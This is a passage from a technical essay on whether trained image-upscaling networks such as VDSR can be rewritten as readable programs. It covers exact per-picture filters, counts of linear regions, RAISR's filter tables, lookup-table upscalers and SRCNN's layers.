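Every further layer multiplies what is already there by another pair of matrices and adds one more constant. After L layers, the last of which has no ReLU, the result is

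y = Fx₀ + r

F = W_L D_L₋₁ W_L₋₁ … D₁ W₁

r = b_L + W_L D_L₋₁ b_L₋₁ + … + W_L D_L₋₁ W_L₋₁ … W₂ D₁ b₁

F has one column for each input pixel and one row for each output pixel, and each row is that output pixel's effective filter. The offset r has one number per output pixel and consists of the biases that reach the output through switches that are on. Papers on the subject call r the residual, but it differs from VDSR's residual, which is the whole correction Fx₀ + r.

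In the three-pixel network, W₁ has the rows (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). For the pixels (10, 20, 40), only the first switch is on, so D₁W₁ keeps the first row and sets the second to zero. The output weights 0.5 and −0.5 turn this into (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding b, which is (0, 1, 0) as a filter, gives (−0.5, 1.5, 0), the filter in the second case above.

VDSR also adds its input back at the end, so its complete filter is a row of F plus a weight of 1 on the pixel itself. The bicubic enlargement before the network is a fixed weighted sum, so it can be multiplied into the filter too. At twofold enlargement, this turns the 1,681 weights on the blurry image into 576 weights on a 24×24 block of original pixels. The theorem also covers the leaky ReLUs of waifu2x's upconv_7. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues define a unit's gain as its output divided by its input. For these leaky ReLUs the gain is 1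 or 0.1, and these values replace the ones and zeros in D.

### Reading off a column or a row

Nobody needs to write out F in full. For an image of a million pixels, the VDSR version would have a trillion entries, nearly all of them zero. Any part of it can be measured by experiment:

1. Run the picture through the network and record the state of every switch.
2. Hold the switches in those states and feed in an all-black image. The output is r.
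3. With the switches still held, feed in an image that is black except for one pixel of value 1. The output minus r is one column of F, which shows how that input pixel contributes to each output pixel.
4. For a row, pick an output pixel and calculate its gradient, meaning how fast it changes as each input pixel changes. Deep-learning software does this automatically, because training relies on the same operation.

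With the three-pixel network's switches frozen in their states for (10, 20, 40), the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the correct weights, −0.5, 1.5 and 0. The switches must be frozen because otherwise the input (1, 0, 0) turns both of them off and the output is 0 instead of −0.5.

Recording the switches can take a lot of memory. *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a figure of 4,147 gigabytes for storing all the ReLU activations of EDSR, a large upscaler from 2017. The paper's tool, LinearScope, avoids this storage by sending the picture and the test image through the network side by side. At each ReLU, the picture determines the switch settings, and the tool applies the same settings to the test image. On one graphics card, it produced more than two rows or columns per second for EDSR. The much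 smaller VDSR has 19 ReLU layers of 64 channels, or 1,216 switches per pixel, so the record for a million-pixel image fits in 152 megabytes at one bit per switch.

### What the filters of trained upscalers look like

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues first extracted filters from their own upscaler, a network of 280,000 constants that scores slightly higher than VDSR. In flat areas, the filters were narrow and symmetric, much like those of bilinear or bicubic interpolation. Next to sharp lines, they stretched along the line, which reminded the researchers of edge-directed methods such as NEDI. Near complicated detail, they were larger and matched the shape of the detail. One filter from a baboon's face showed the outline of the eye and ripples that followed the wrinkles around it.

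These pictures show columns of F, or how one input pixel affects the output. *A Tour of Convolutional Networks* adds the rows, which show how the network builds one output pixel, and compares EDSR with bicubic interpolation and a four-layer network from a programming tutorial. Unlike the fixed bicubic filter, the tutorial network's filters change at edges and in texture, but they do not follow shapes clearly. EDSR's columns follow shapes so closely that a viewer can guess a filter's position in the picture from the filter alone.

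A third set of filters comes from a much larger network that enlarges images sixteenfold. In *Multi-Grid Back-Projection Networks*, Navarrete Michelini, Chen and colleagues (2021) again found filters that resemble bicubic interpolation in flat areas. Elsewhere the filters followed strands of hair and the edges of fingers, sometimes for several hundred pixels.

The offset r was small in all the upscalers that the group examined in the first two papers, so the filters produce most of the output. In image classifiers, by contrast, the offset supplied most of the final score, from 78.5% in AlexNet to 95.0% in DenseNet-161 on average over 100 pictures. The size of r in the upscalers is less clear, because the group judged it by eye and gave no figure in grey levels. An offset of one or two levels would look negligible in a picture but still matter for an output match, because VDSR's typical error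 is only about two levels smaller than that of bicubic interpolation.

The flat-area result is encouraging for a rewrite, because a readable program could use one fixed filter over much of a typical picture. The edge result is less informative. It shows that a trained upscaler probably does something similar to NEDI, but filters that look similar in pictures can have different weights, and none of these examples is from VDSR or waifu2x.

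### The singular vectors of EDSR

A row or a column shows F one pixel at a time. To see how F acts on a whole image, *A Tour of Convolutional Networks* uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into pairs of patterns:

Fx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u an output pattern and each σ a strength. The dot product v·x measures how much of the pattern v the image x contains. The frozen network multiplies that amount by σ and adds that much of u to the output. LinearScope finds the strongest pair without writing out F. It starts from random noise and multiplies it repeatedly by F and F's transpose until the strongest pattern dominates. It then subtracts that pair and starts again to find the next one.

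For a fixed filter like bicubic interpolation, the patterns are waves that cover the entire image. At fourfold enlargement, EDSR's strongest output patterns were instead smooth, recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye, a nose or a corner. Their input patterns were small patches of fine ripples. Weaker pairs covered more of the image and contained finer detail. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues describe the patterns as localised, oriented and limited to a band of detail sizes, like wavelets and the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The tutorial network enlarges less well, and its output patterns did not show such clear features.

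F is specific to one picture, so finding an eye among its patterns is not evidence that EDSR stores an eye and pastes it in. A portrait gives an F with an eye among its patterns, and a picture of a zebra gives an F with parts of the zebra. The patterns describe what the network did to that picture after all its switches were set, and are not a fixed dictionary that a programmer could copy into a new upscaler.

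### Denoisers with no biases

DnCNN, a denoising network, is the closest relative of VDSR whose filters researchers have studied this way. It has nearly the same layout as VDSR, with 20 layers of 3×3 filters, 64 channels and a connection that carries the input to the end. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed every additive constant, or bias, from DnCNN and retrained it. Without biases, r is zero and the output is exactly Fx, where F is also the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output pixel changes with each input pixel.

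Removing the biases did not reduce quality at the noise levels used for training, and it greatly improved quality at others. In ordinary DnCNN, the offset was small at its training noise levels, but beyond them it grew explosively and performance collapsed. So an r that is small in one set of tests may not stay small on unfamiliar pictures. If VDSR behaves the same way, which Mohan and colleagues did not test, a rewrite that dropped r could match it well on clean photographs but fail on noisy ones, for example.

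The bias-free filters adapt much as the upscalers' filters do. In each example the weights added up to 1, so the filter was a local average, though some weights were negative. It averaged over a wide neighbourhood in even areas, but near a boundary it averaged pixels on only one side of it. The filters widened as the noise increased, because averaging more pixels cancels more noise. The other architectures the team tested, including a U-Net, gave similar filters.

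Mohan and colleagues also decomposed F for ten pictures with heavy noise. Most of the strengths were close to zero, and for the rest, the input and output patterns were nearly the same. A matrix with these properties is close to a projection, which keeps the part of the image made of certain patterns and discards everything else. The patterns it kept looked like features of the clean picture, and the ones it discarded looked like noise. The number of patterns it kept, measured as d = σ₁² + σ₂² + …, was roughly inversely proportional to the noise level, so doubling the noise roughly halved the number.

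This general description also fits older wavelet methods, and it doesn't tell a programmer how to find the right patterns in a new picture. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) goes further by using a denoiser whose output comes from the gradient of a single function, the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to a noisy image. The denoiser's Jacobian is I + σ²H, where I is the identity matrix, σ is here the noise level, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of that function. The filter at each pixel therefore depends on how sharply the probability falls off around the image. The formula is exact, but the probability function is itself a trained network that would still have to be turned into a hand-written algorithm.

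Because the network has no biases, multiplying every pixel by the same positive number multiplies the input to every ReLU by that number too. No ReLU switches on or off, so a dimmed copy of a picture gets exactly the same filters as the original. Biases would remove this guarantee, because a ReLU with a negative bias can be on for a bright picture and off for a dimmed copy.

### Why an exact filter is not yet an algorithm

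Navarrete Michelini and colleagues stress that, for a given picture, the filters and offsets can replace the network and produce exactly the same output. The resulting program is very simple, but each picture needs its own set of filters and offsets. For a million-pixel image, the program would contain 1.68 billion weights, about 2,500 times as many numbers as VDSR itself.

Each of the four cases for the three-pixel network includes a filter and the condition for using it. Freezing VDSR gives the filters without the conditions. The only way described so far to find the right filter for a new picture is to run VDSR and see which switches are on, so a program built on these filters would have to contain the original network as a subroutine.

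In principle the conditions can be written out too. Each switch depends on whether a weighted sum of pixels is above a threshold, so one case would read "if all these inequalities hold, use this filter". The number of inequalities follows from the way VDSR's layers overlap. One output pixel reads a 3×3 block of positions in the channels of layer 19. That block depends on 5×5 positions in layer 18, and so on back to 39×39 positions in layer 1. Every position has 64 channels, each with its own ReLU:

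64 × (3² + 5² + 7² + … + 39²) = 64 × 10,659 = 682,176

So up to 682,176 switches decide the 1,681 weights of a single output pixel. In the three-pixel network, two switches decide three weights.

Not all of these switches matter for every picture. Kim and colleagues note in a figure caption that most values in VDSR's channels are zero after the ReLUs, so most switches are off. A unit that is on also has no effect if every path from it to the output passes through a unit that is off. This shortens the calculation for any one picture, but a general program must include all the switches because different ones matter for different pictures.

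The inequalities also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. A switch in layer 1 compares a weighted sum of nine pixels with a threshold, and a person might recognise the nine weights as an edge detector. A switch in layer 10 depends on 21×21 = 441 pixels, and the weights on those pixels are not fixed until all the switches in layers 1 to 9 are known.

### How many filters there could be

A network with n switches has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, as *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes. For one pixel of VDSR, that limit is 2^682,176, a number with more than 205,000 digits. Most of these patterns can never occur. At twofold enlargement, the pixel depends on a 24×24 block of the small image, and a block of 8-bit pixels can take only 256^576 forms, a number with about 1,390 digits. Each block gives one pattern for each of the four possible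 positions of the new pixel relative to the original ones, so at most 4 × 256^576 patterns can occur.

Different patterns can also lead to the same formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and six ReLUs. Only seven of the 64 possible patterns occur, and they produce just three formulas: 0, −x and −y. The whole network is equivalent to max(−y, min(0, −x)), which a patient reader could find by working through the seven patterns, as with the four cases above.

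The set of inputs that share an activation pattern is called an activation region, and the set over which the network follows one linear formula is called a linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in use, which do not always give the same count. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that activation regions are convex, so if two images have the same pattern, every blend of them has it too.

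The maximum number of regions a network can have grows exponentially with depth, but reaching it requires units that turn on and off many times as the input changes steadily. In a typical network, a unit does so only a few times. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space is at most about a constant times Nᵏ/k!, a formula that includes the number of units N and the number of inputs k but not the depth.

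They then counted regions in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. A network with three layers of 32 units has 96 switches and so 2⁹⁶ possible patterns, about 8 × 10²⁸. Along straight lines through the space of images, the count stayed close to 96. For a network of the same size that learned to label random points on a plane, the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the count started near that number. It rose only by a small factor during training, even when the labels were random and the network had to memorise them.

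The numbers are small largely because Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only on lines and planes. For the full 784-dimensional space of digit images, their theorem again allows up to 2⁹⁶ regions, because there are more inputs than units. VDSR has more units than inputs, so the formula reduces its count. With N = 682,176 and k = 576, it gives a number with about 2,020 digits, down from 205,000. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes that no two units share weights, whereas a convolution uses the same weights at every position. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for convolutional networks but had not checked the details.

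Even a surprisingly small number of patterns can therefore be far too many to list. There is also no general shortcut for counting them. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is intractable even with a single hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is hard. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier, as the one-line example shows. But we can't rely on a standard procedure to find the number of cases in VDSR's shortest rewrite.

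### Regions near real pictures

A rewritten upscaler only has to handle pictures that people might enlarge, a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) measure how densely the boundaries between regions are packed around the data a network works on. They average over small random shifts to all the biases so that the measure does not depend on the exact position of any one boundary. They show that this density is lower when a network's inner layers represent the data with few independent features. They also reproduce others' earlier finding that the number of regions near the training data drops sharply late in training. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions along line segments and reports that networks use fewer regions as the task becomes more complex.

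All three results suggest that a trained network may be simpler near its data than its size implies. But they come from other kinds of network, and VDSR's four hours of training may have ended before any such late drop. Mohan and colleagues studied a network shaped like VDSR, and they warn that their analysis is "very local" because a small change in the picture flips some switches and so changes the filter.

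None of these counts measures how much the filter changes. Hanin and Rolnick show that neighbouring regions nearly always have different formulas, but a difference in the fifth decimal place counts the same as a change from a horizontal filter to a vertical one. A program that only has to match the network's output to within half a grey level could treat thousands of nearly identical filters as one. How hard the network is to rewrite by hand depends on how many filters remain after this merging and how simple a test can choose between them. Upscalers such as RAISR, which pick from a table of fitted filters, offer a way to measure both.

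## Replacing the network with a selection rule and a table of filters

Freezing VDSR's switches gives the exact filter for every pixel, but choosing filters for a new picture still requires running the network. RAISR, an upscaler that Google researchers published in 2016, instead chooses each pixel's filter by measuring three properties of the edges around it and using them to look up a filter in a table. People wrote this selection rule and a computer fitted the filters, which makes RAISR the closest existing thing to a learned upscaler that a person can read.

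### The steps of RAISR

Romano, Isidoro and Milanfar (2016), in *RAISR*, enlarge the brightness channel of a picture in six steps.

1. A cheap formula, either bilinear or bicubic interpolation, enlarges the picture.
2. Around each pixel of the enlargement, the program measures how brightness changes across a 9×9 block.
3. From these measurements it calculates the angle, strength and coherence of the local edge.
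4. It rounds them to one of 24 angles, three strengths and three coherences, which gives 216 possible combinations, or buckets.
5. The bucket and the pixel's position relative to the original pixels select an 11×11 filter. The program multiplies the filter's 121 weights by the matching pixels of the cheap enlargement and adds up the products.
6. It blends the filtered picture with the cheap one, relying on the cheap one in flat areas.

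In their benchmark tests, Romano and colleagues used bicubic interpolation in step 1 and finished with iterative back-projection. Bicubic interpolation alone enlarges the colour channels, as in VDSR.

### Angle, strength and coherence

Let gx and gy be the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at a pixel. Over the 81 pixels of the block, the program adds up three products, with a weight w that is largest near the centre:

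a = Σ w·gx²

b = Σ w·gx·gy

c = Σ w·gy²

These sums form a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c). Its two eigenvalues are

λ₁ = ½(a + c + √((a − c)² + 4b²))

λ₂ = ½(a + c − √((a − c)² + 4b²))

λ₁ is the average squared change in the direction where brightness changes most, and λ₂ is the same quantity at right angles to it. The three properties are then:

- angle = ½ × atan2(2b, a − c), where atan2(y, x) is the direction of the point (x, y)
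- strength = √λ₁
- coherence = (√λ₁ − √λ₂) / (√λ₁ + √λ₂)

The angle is the direction of steepest change, so the edge runs at right angles to it. Coherence lies between 0 and 1 and is high when all the changes point the same way.

Suppose the weights add up to 1, and half of the weight falls on pixels where brightness rises by 40 levels from left to right. If the rest of the block is flat, a is 800, and b and c are 0. The strength is about 28 and the coherence is 1, which describes a clean vertical edge. If the other half of the weight instead falls on pixels where brightness rises by 40 levels from top to bottom, a and c are both 800. The strength is still about 28, but the coherence drops to 0, which describes a corner. A thin line has opposite changes on its two sides. Squaring these changes before averaging keeps them from canceling, so the line still counts as a strong edge.

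### One filter for each bucket

At twofold enlargement, a new pixel can sit in four positions relative to the original ones. The cheap formula uses different weights in each position, so each bucket needs four filters, or 864 in total. To fit one of them, the computer collects training patches that belong to that bucket and position. Each patch becomes a row of 121 numbers in a matrix A, and the true pixel at its centre goes into a list b. The filter with the smallest squared error is

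h = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb

NEDI solves the same equation again for each new pixel near an edge, whereas RAISR solves it in advance, using 10,000 advertising banners. Training takes about an hour, according to Milanfar (2016) in *Enhance! RAISR Sharp Images with Machine Learning*.

A reliable filter needs at least 100,000 patches, but some buckets get few because pictures contain many more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones. Romano and colleagues therefore use each patch in eight versions, made by rotating and mirroring it.

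They also sharpen the true pictures before fitting, which raises the score by 0.24 dB on Set5 but leaves halos and amplified noise in the filtered picture. The blending in step 6 reduces these faults. For each pixel, the program records which of its eight neighbours are darker than it. Along an edge, the darker neighbours and the others form two sizeable connected groups, whereas noise scatters them. The program gives the filtered pixel more weight when the smallest connected group is larger.

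### Which parts a person wrote

The table holds 24 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 121 = 104,544 fitted constants, about a sixth as many as VDSR has. Because of the rotated and mirrored patches, most of the filters should be rotated or mirrored copies of others. If the symmetry is exact, only an eighth of the constants, or 13,068, are independent.

Everything else is hand-written: the fast enlargement, the three measurements, the number of buckets, the blending and the back-projection. A person can also say what each filter is for, such as a strong, straight edge at 45 degrees. Romano and colleagues found that the filters smooth more along the edge and sharpen more across it as coherence increases, and that their effect becomes more intense as strength increases. The individual weights are harder to work out, and the team considered the filters "nearly impossible to construct by hand".

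### Quality and speed

In their own tests at twofold enlargement, Romano and colleagues measured RAISR at 36.15 dB on Set5 and 32.13 dB on Set14. Those scores are 64% and 68% of the way from bicubic interpolation to VDSR. They found that SRCNN and the full version of A+ scored higher, but that RAISR ran one to two orders of magnitude faster than the methods they compared it with.

Other researchers got weaker results with RAISR. In *Learning Steerable Function for Efficient Image Resampling*, Li, Chen and colleagues measured 35.57 dB on Set5, which closes about half of the gap to VDSR. On Urban100, whose images contain long repeated patterns, RAISR closed 45% of the gap. RAISR's speed depends on the implementation. In *Practical Single-Image Super-Resolution Using Look-Up Table*, Jo and Kim (2021) timed A+ at 1,748 milliseconds for a 1280×720 image on a desktop computer. Their supplement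 estimated from published timings that RAISR would need roughly 97 milliseconds on the same machine, but an unofficial version took 2.6 seconds.

### A+ and its anchors

A+ also picks a fitted linear formula for each patch, namely the matrix of the most similar stored pattern, or anchor. Timofte, De Smet and Van Gool introduced its predecessor in *Anchored Neighborhood Regression for Fast Example-Based Super-Resolution* (2013). In *A+*, they combined it with an approach that fits a separate function to each cluster of patches. A+ fits each matrix to the training patches around its anchor as well as to neighbouring anchors.

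In A+ the selection rule is therefore fitted too. The condition "this patch is closer to anchor 517 than to any other" is precise, but a reader can't tell from it what kind of patch qualifies. The full version has 1,024 anchors, and search time grows with the number of anchors, whereas RAISR calculates each patch's bucket directly.

The fitted rule seems to be more efficient. Romano and colleagues found that a fast version of A+ with 16 anchors was about as good as RAISR with 216 buckets. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result suggests that angle, strength and coherence are not the best summary of a patch.

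### Storing every answer in a table

If a network reads few enough pixels, a program can store its output for every possible input. For SR-LUT, Jo and Kim trained a six-layer network that reads a 2×2 block of pixels, ran it on every combination of four grey levels and saved the results. For an enlargement factor r and n input pixels, the table needs 256ⁿ × r² bytes. With four pixels and fourfold enlargement, that comes to 64 gigabytes.

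A practical version stores only every sixteenth grey level and interpolates between the entries. For two pixels with levels 24 and 60, for example, it takes a quarter of the entry for (16, 48), a quarter of the entry for (16, 64) and half of the entry for (32, 64). This shrinks the four-pixel table to 1.274 megabytes and lowers the score on Set5 at fourfold enlargement only from 29.90 to 29.82 dB. The program also looks up each block in four rotations and averages the results, so that each result depends on a 3×3 area of pixels.

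Apart from rounding, the full table matches the output of a trained network without containing the network. But it doesn't explain that output, because it lists answers without the reasons for them.

The table also quickly becomes too large to store as the number of input pixels grows. For fourfold enlargement with only every sixteenth level stored, *Reconstructed Convolution Module Based Look-Up Tables for Efficient Image Super-Resolution* (2023) gives a table size of 1.726 terabytes for a 3×3 block and 8.2 × 10¹⁶ petabytes for a 5×5 block. VDSR reads 41×41 = 1,681 pixels, so a full table would need 256^1,681 entries, a number with 4,049 digits. Storing every sixteenth level reduces this to 17^1,681, which still has 2,069 digits.

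Later methods avoid the problem by splitting one large table into many small ones. *Toward DNN of LUTs* (2023) combines several tables, so the total size grows in proportion to the number of pixels covered, and reports gains of up to 1.1 dB over a single table. The 2023 paper on reconstructed convolution uses tables with a single input, each of which is a curve that maps a grey level to its contribution to the output. A 5×5 block needs only 100 kilobytes this way. *PixelSR* (2026) still calls the trade-off between table size and receptive field a significant challenge, though it credits this method with a practical solution.

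In *ShiftLUT*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) roughly match VDSR's image quality. They train a network whose channels are shifted by different amounts, which widens the receptive field to 65×65, and then convert every convolution into single-input tables. At fourfold enlargement, the tables occupy 104 kilobytes and average 28.19 dB over five test sets, compared with 28.07 dB for VDSR. On a phone, the tables take 84 milliseconds and VDSR takes 13.7 seconds. ShiftLUT's higher average comes mainly from the comics in Manga109, where it leads by 0.66 dB. VDSR is slightly ahead on Set5, BSDS100 and Urban100.

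The quality roughly matches, and each table is simple enough to plot as a curve. But the tables are arranged in layers, like the network they came from, so a curve in a late layer is as hard to interpret as one of VDSR's late switches.

### Hand-written filters with fitted settings

RAISR has a readable rule for choosing filters but unreadable filters. LeRF, the method from Li and colleagues, is the other way round. Its filters all come from one formula, an elongated Gaussian, and a small network chooses three settings for each original pixel. The weight of that pixel in a new pixel at offset d is proportional to

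exp(−½ dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where Σ is a 2×2 matrix with rows (σx², ρσxσy) and (ρσxσy, σy²). The settings σx and σy control the width of the filter in each direction, and ρ tilts it. To save time, the program stores the network's choices in lookup tables.

Maps of the three settings are easy to interpret, but the network that produces them remains unexplained. In the examples from Li and colleagues, the map of ρ separates edges that lean one way from edges that lean the other, and the maps of σx and σy highlight horizontal and vertical lines.

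LeRF scores 35.71 dB on Set5 at twofold enlargement, but only with a second trained stage that processes the picture before the Gaussian filters. Without that stage the score drops to 34.43 dB, only 0.79 dB above bicubic interpolation. A likely reason is that Gaussian weights are never negative, so the filter can average pixels but can't sharpen an edge. *IM-LUT* (2025) argues more broadly that a single class of filters often fails to capture the variety of textures in pictures.

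*Procedural Kernel Networks* (Wronski, 2021) applies the same idea to several hand-written filters, using a network with fewer than 20,000 constants. In one test, the filter removes noise by averaging similar pixels, and a single setting controls its strength. At one noise level, the best single setting for each picture gave 27.90 dB, and letting the network vary the setting across the picture gave 28.49 dB. Wronski also searched for the best setting at every point, using the clean picture as a guide, and reached 29.03 dB. The filter itself therefore limits any rule for choosing the setting at that resolution to about 29.03 dB.

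For enlargement, Wronski used an elongated Gaussian and judged by eye that the results were better than those of Lanczos interpolation. An earlier project had used the same kind of filter with hand-written rules for its shape. In *Procedural Kernel (Neural) Networks*, a blog post about the work, Wronski recalls spending weeks tuning those rules, whereas the network took ten minutes to train.

The table below compares these methods at twofold enlargement, with PSNR in dB. The SR-LUT scores are for a version that reads three pixels.

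| Method | Choice of filter | Filter weights | Set5 | Set14 | Urban100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | Same everywhere | Hand-written | 33.64 | 30.32 | 26.87 |
| RAISR | Hand-written | Fitted | 35.57 | 31.71 | 28.64 |
| LeRF | Fitted | Hand-written formula after a fitted stage | 35.71 | 31.98 | 28.86 |
| SR-LUT | None | None, stores outputs | 35.64 | 31.88 | 28.49 |
| A+ | Fitted | Fitted | 36.57 | 32.34 | 29.23 |
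| VDSR | Fitted | Fitted | 37.53 | 32.97 | 30.77 |

The scores in the first three rows come from Li and colleagues, and those for SR-LUT and A+ come from Jo and Kim. Small differences mean little because the test conditions vary. Still, RAISR, LeRF and SR-LUT all score about halfway between bicubic interpolation and VDSR, although they work in very different ways.

### Imitating another algorithm with a table

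All of these methods aim to reproduce the true image. A table can also imitate another program if that program's outputs replace the true pixels in the list b. *BLADE* (Getreuer, Garcia-Dorado and colleagues, 2017), a generalisation of RAISR, did this for three hand-written algorithms.

The bilateral filter smooths a picture by averaging nearby pixels of similar brightness. With 216 filters of size 7×7, the table's output agreed with the bilateral filter's at 37.30 dB, a typical difference of about 3.5 grey levels. Agreement was 34.77 dB (4.7 levels) for total-variation flow, a gradual smoothing process, and 40.94 dB (2.3 levels) with only 72 filters for edge tangent flow, which smooths along edges. All three are well short of the roughly 54 dB that would count as an output match.

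The differences between the three are probably related to the selection rule. Edge tangent flow depends mainly on the direction of the edge, which the rule measures. The bilateral filter depends on how much each neighbour differs in brightness from the centre, which three summary numbers can't capture. Using finer buckets, with 216 filters instead of 24, raised the agreement only from 37.00 to 37.30 dB. The 7×7 window may also have cut off part of the filter. Getreuer and colleagues call the hand-written selection "probably the biggest weakness" of the method from a machine-learning point of view.

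### Fitting the table to VDSR

The same procedure would work with VDSR as the program to imitate. Nobody appears to have published such a table for VDSR or waifu2x, so the idea remains a proposal. It would take four steps:

1. Run VDSR on a large collection of small pictures. No true enlargements are needed, so any picture will do.
2. Sort the pixels of the bicubic enlargement into buckets by angle, strength and coherence.
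3. Solve h = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb for each bucket and position, with VDSR's outputs in b.
4. Enlarge new pictures with the table and compare the results with VDSR's.

The filters would probably be much like RAISR's before sharpening. VDSR's training pushes its output towards the average of the plausible images. With enough examples, fitting a filter to that average gives the same weights as fitting it to the true images, because the deviations cancel out.

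Using VDSR's output as the target makes the remaining error easier to interpret, because all of it is behaviour that the table has failed to reproduce. If the target were the true image, the error would include detail that no program could recover from the small picture. BLADE's training procedure also estimates the error separately for each filter, so the estimates would show which kinds of edge the table handles badly.

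Published scores on Set5 imply a typical error of 3.97 grey levels for RAISR and 3.39 for VDSR. If VDSR's error is unrelated to the difference between the two outputs, that difference is √(3.97² − 3.39²), or about 2.1 levels, which corresponds to an agreement of 42 dB. By this rough estimate, a table of RAISR's size would probably miss an output match by a wide margin, though fitting it directly to VDSR might improve the agreement somewhat.

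waifu2x's upconv_7 would be harder to imitate because it works in colour. BLADE's colour version uses three filters per bucket, each of which reads all three channels. A table with RAISR's buckets and filter size would then need nine times as many constants, or 940,896, which is more than the 552,480 in upconv_7 itself.

### Turning the table into a formula

Even a perfect table would leave 104,544 numbers to explain. The next step would be to replace them with a formula in angle, strength and coherence. The trends that Romano and colleagues observed suggest a starting point. Let u be the distance from the new pixel to an original pixel measured along the edge, and v the distance measured across it. A candidate for the weight is

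G(u; s) × [(1 + k)·G(v; t) − k·G(v; 2t)]

where G(x; s) is a Gaussian curve of width s. The first factor averages along the edge. The bracket subtracts a wide curve from a narrow one, which gives negative weights on either side and so sharpens across the edge. RAISR's own sharpening step uses the same kind of subtraction, and LeRF's plain Gaussian lacks it. The program would divide the weights by their total to keep flat areas at the right brightness.

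The angle only determines which way u and v point. The widths s and t and the amount of sharpening k could each be a constant plus a multiple of strength plus a multiple of coherence. That makes nine fitted constants, each with a purpose a person can state. The formula gives a weight for any distance, so the four pixel positions don't need separate versions.

Wronski's search for the best possible settings would be a useful check before anyone writes the selection rule. For each pixel, it would find the values of s, t and k that bring the formula closest to VDSR's exact filter. If even those values leave a large difference, the problem is the form of the formula, and no selection rule can fix it.

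### Results that would count for or against the proposal

An investigator could test the selection rule directly by extracting VDSR's exact filters for thousands of pixels in the same bucket and measuring how much they vary. If the filters are nearly identical, angle, strength and coherence capture most of what determines which filter VDSR applies. If they vary widely, the rule is missing something important, and refitting the table would only average over the differences.

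Adding buckets would help show what is missing. If agreement keeps rising as the buckets get finer, the three measurements are the right ones and the table was too coarse. If it levels off, as it nearly did with the bilateral filter, the program needs other measurements. The missing information might lie further away, because at twofold enlargement RAISR's 11×11 filter depends on only 9×9 original pixels, whereas VDSR draws on 24×24. In that case the largest errors should appear in pictures of buildings and other repeated patterns. Getreuer and colleagues mention a decision tree as an alternative, in which each branch applies a filter and compares the result with a threshold. This is closer to how VDSR's switches work, but a large tree would be hard to read.

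The experiment would also need a control table with the same design, fitted to true images instead of VDSR's output. If both tables agree with VDSR equally well, the one fitted to VDSR has captured only what good upscalers have in common. There would be evidence that the VDSR table had captured something specific to VDSR if it also reproduced the network's mistakes, such as the smeared railing, and the control did not.

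## What the layers of an upscaling network compute

A table of filters fitted to VDSR would imitate only the network's output. Matching its mechanism also requires working out what its layers compute. SRCNN is the natural place to start because its three layers are arranged like the steps of sparse coding, the older method Dong and colleagues compared it with.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding represents a small image patch as the sum of a few patterns from a fixed list, called the dictionary. The patch's code records how much of each pattern to use, and it is sparse because most amounts are zero. An upscaler needs two dictionaries with matching entries, one of blurry patterns and one of sharp versions of the same patterns. The upscaler finds the code for a blurry patch and adds up the sharp patterns in the same amounts.

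Wang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Networks for Image Super-Resolution with Sparse Prior*, define the code as the list z that minimises

‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where y is the blurry patch and the columns of D are the blurry patterns. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute amounts, which makes it costly to use many patterns. In general no formula gives the best z directly, so the program approaches it in rounds:

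zₖ₊₁ = h(Wy + Szₖ), where h(a) = sign(a) × max(|a| − θ, 0)

The function h, known as shrinkage, moves every number towards zero by θ and stops at zero. With θ = 5, it turns 12 into 7, −8 into −3 and 3 into 0. In the classical algorithm, W, S and θ all follow from the dictionary and λ:

W = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L, θ = λ/(2L)

L can be any number at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The term Wy measures how well each pattern matches the patch, and S corrects for the overlap between patterns.

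Take a patch of two pixels, (10, 0), and a dictionary of two patterns, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Let λ = 4 and L = 2, so θ = 1. Both patterns resemble the patch, and the first round gives them the amounts 4 and 3. The second round gives 4.8 and 2.9. The second pattern keeps losing ground because the first already accounts for most of the patch. It reaches zero in the fifteenth round, and the first pattern settles at 8. (The penalty keeps it from reaching 10.)

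Shrinkage is also the difference of two ReLUs, h(a) = ReLU(a − θ) − ReLU(−a − θ), so each round is a weighted sum followed by ReLUs, like a layer of a network.

### The three layers of SRCNN

The first layer of the basic SRCNN has 64 filters of size 9×9. Dong and colleagues interpret this layer as comparing each patch with 64 patterns, which gives 64 numbers per patch. The second layer turns those into 32 numbers that represent the sharp patch. The third layer uses a 5×5 filter to convert the 32 numbers back into pixels and average the patches where they overlap. The three layers have 8,032 weights in total.

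The trained first layer fits this description fairly well. Of the filters that Dong and colleagues single out, five look like edge detectors for different directions, two resemble standard blurring or sharpening filters, and one picks out texture. The second layer is much harder to interpret. They report only that its channels differ mainly in intensity, which isn't enough information to write a program.

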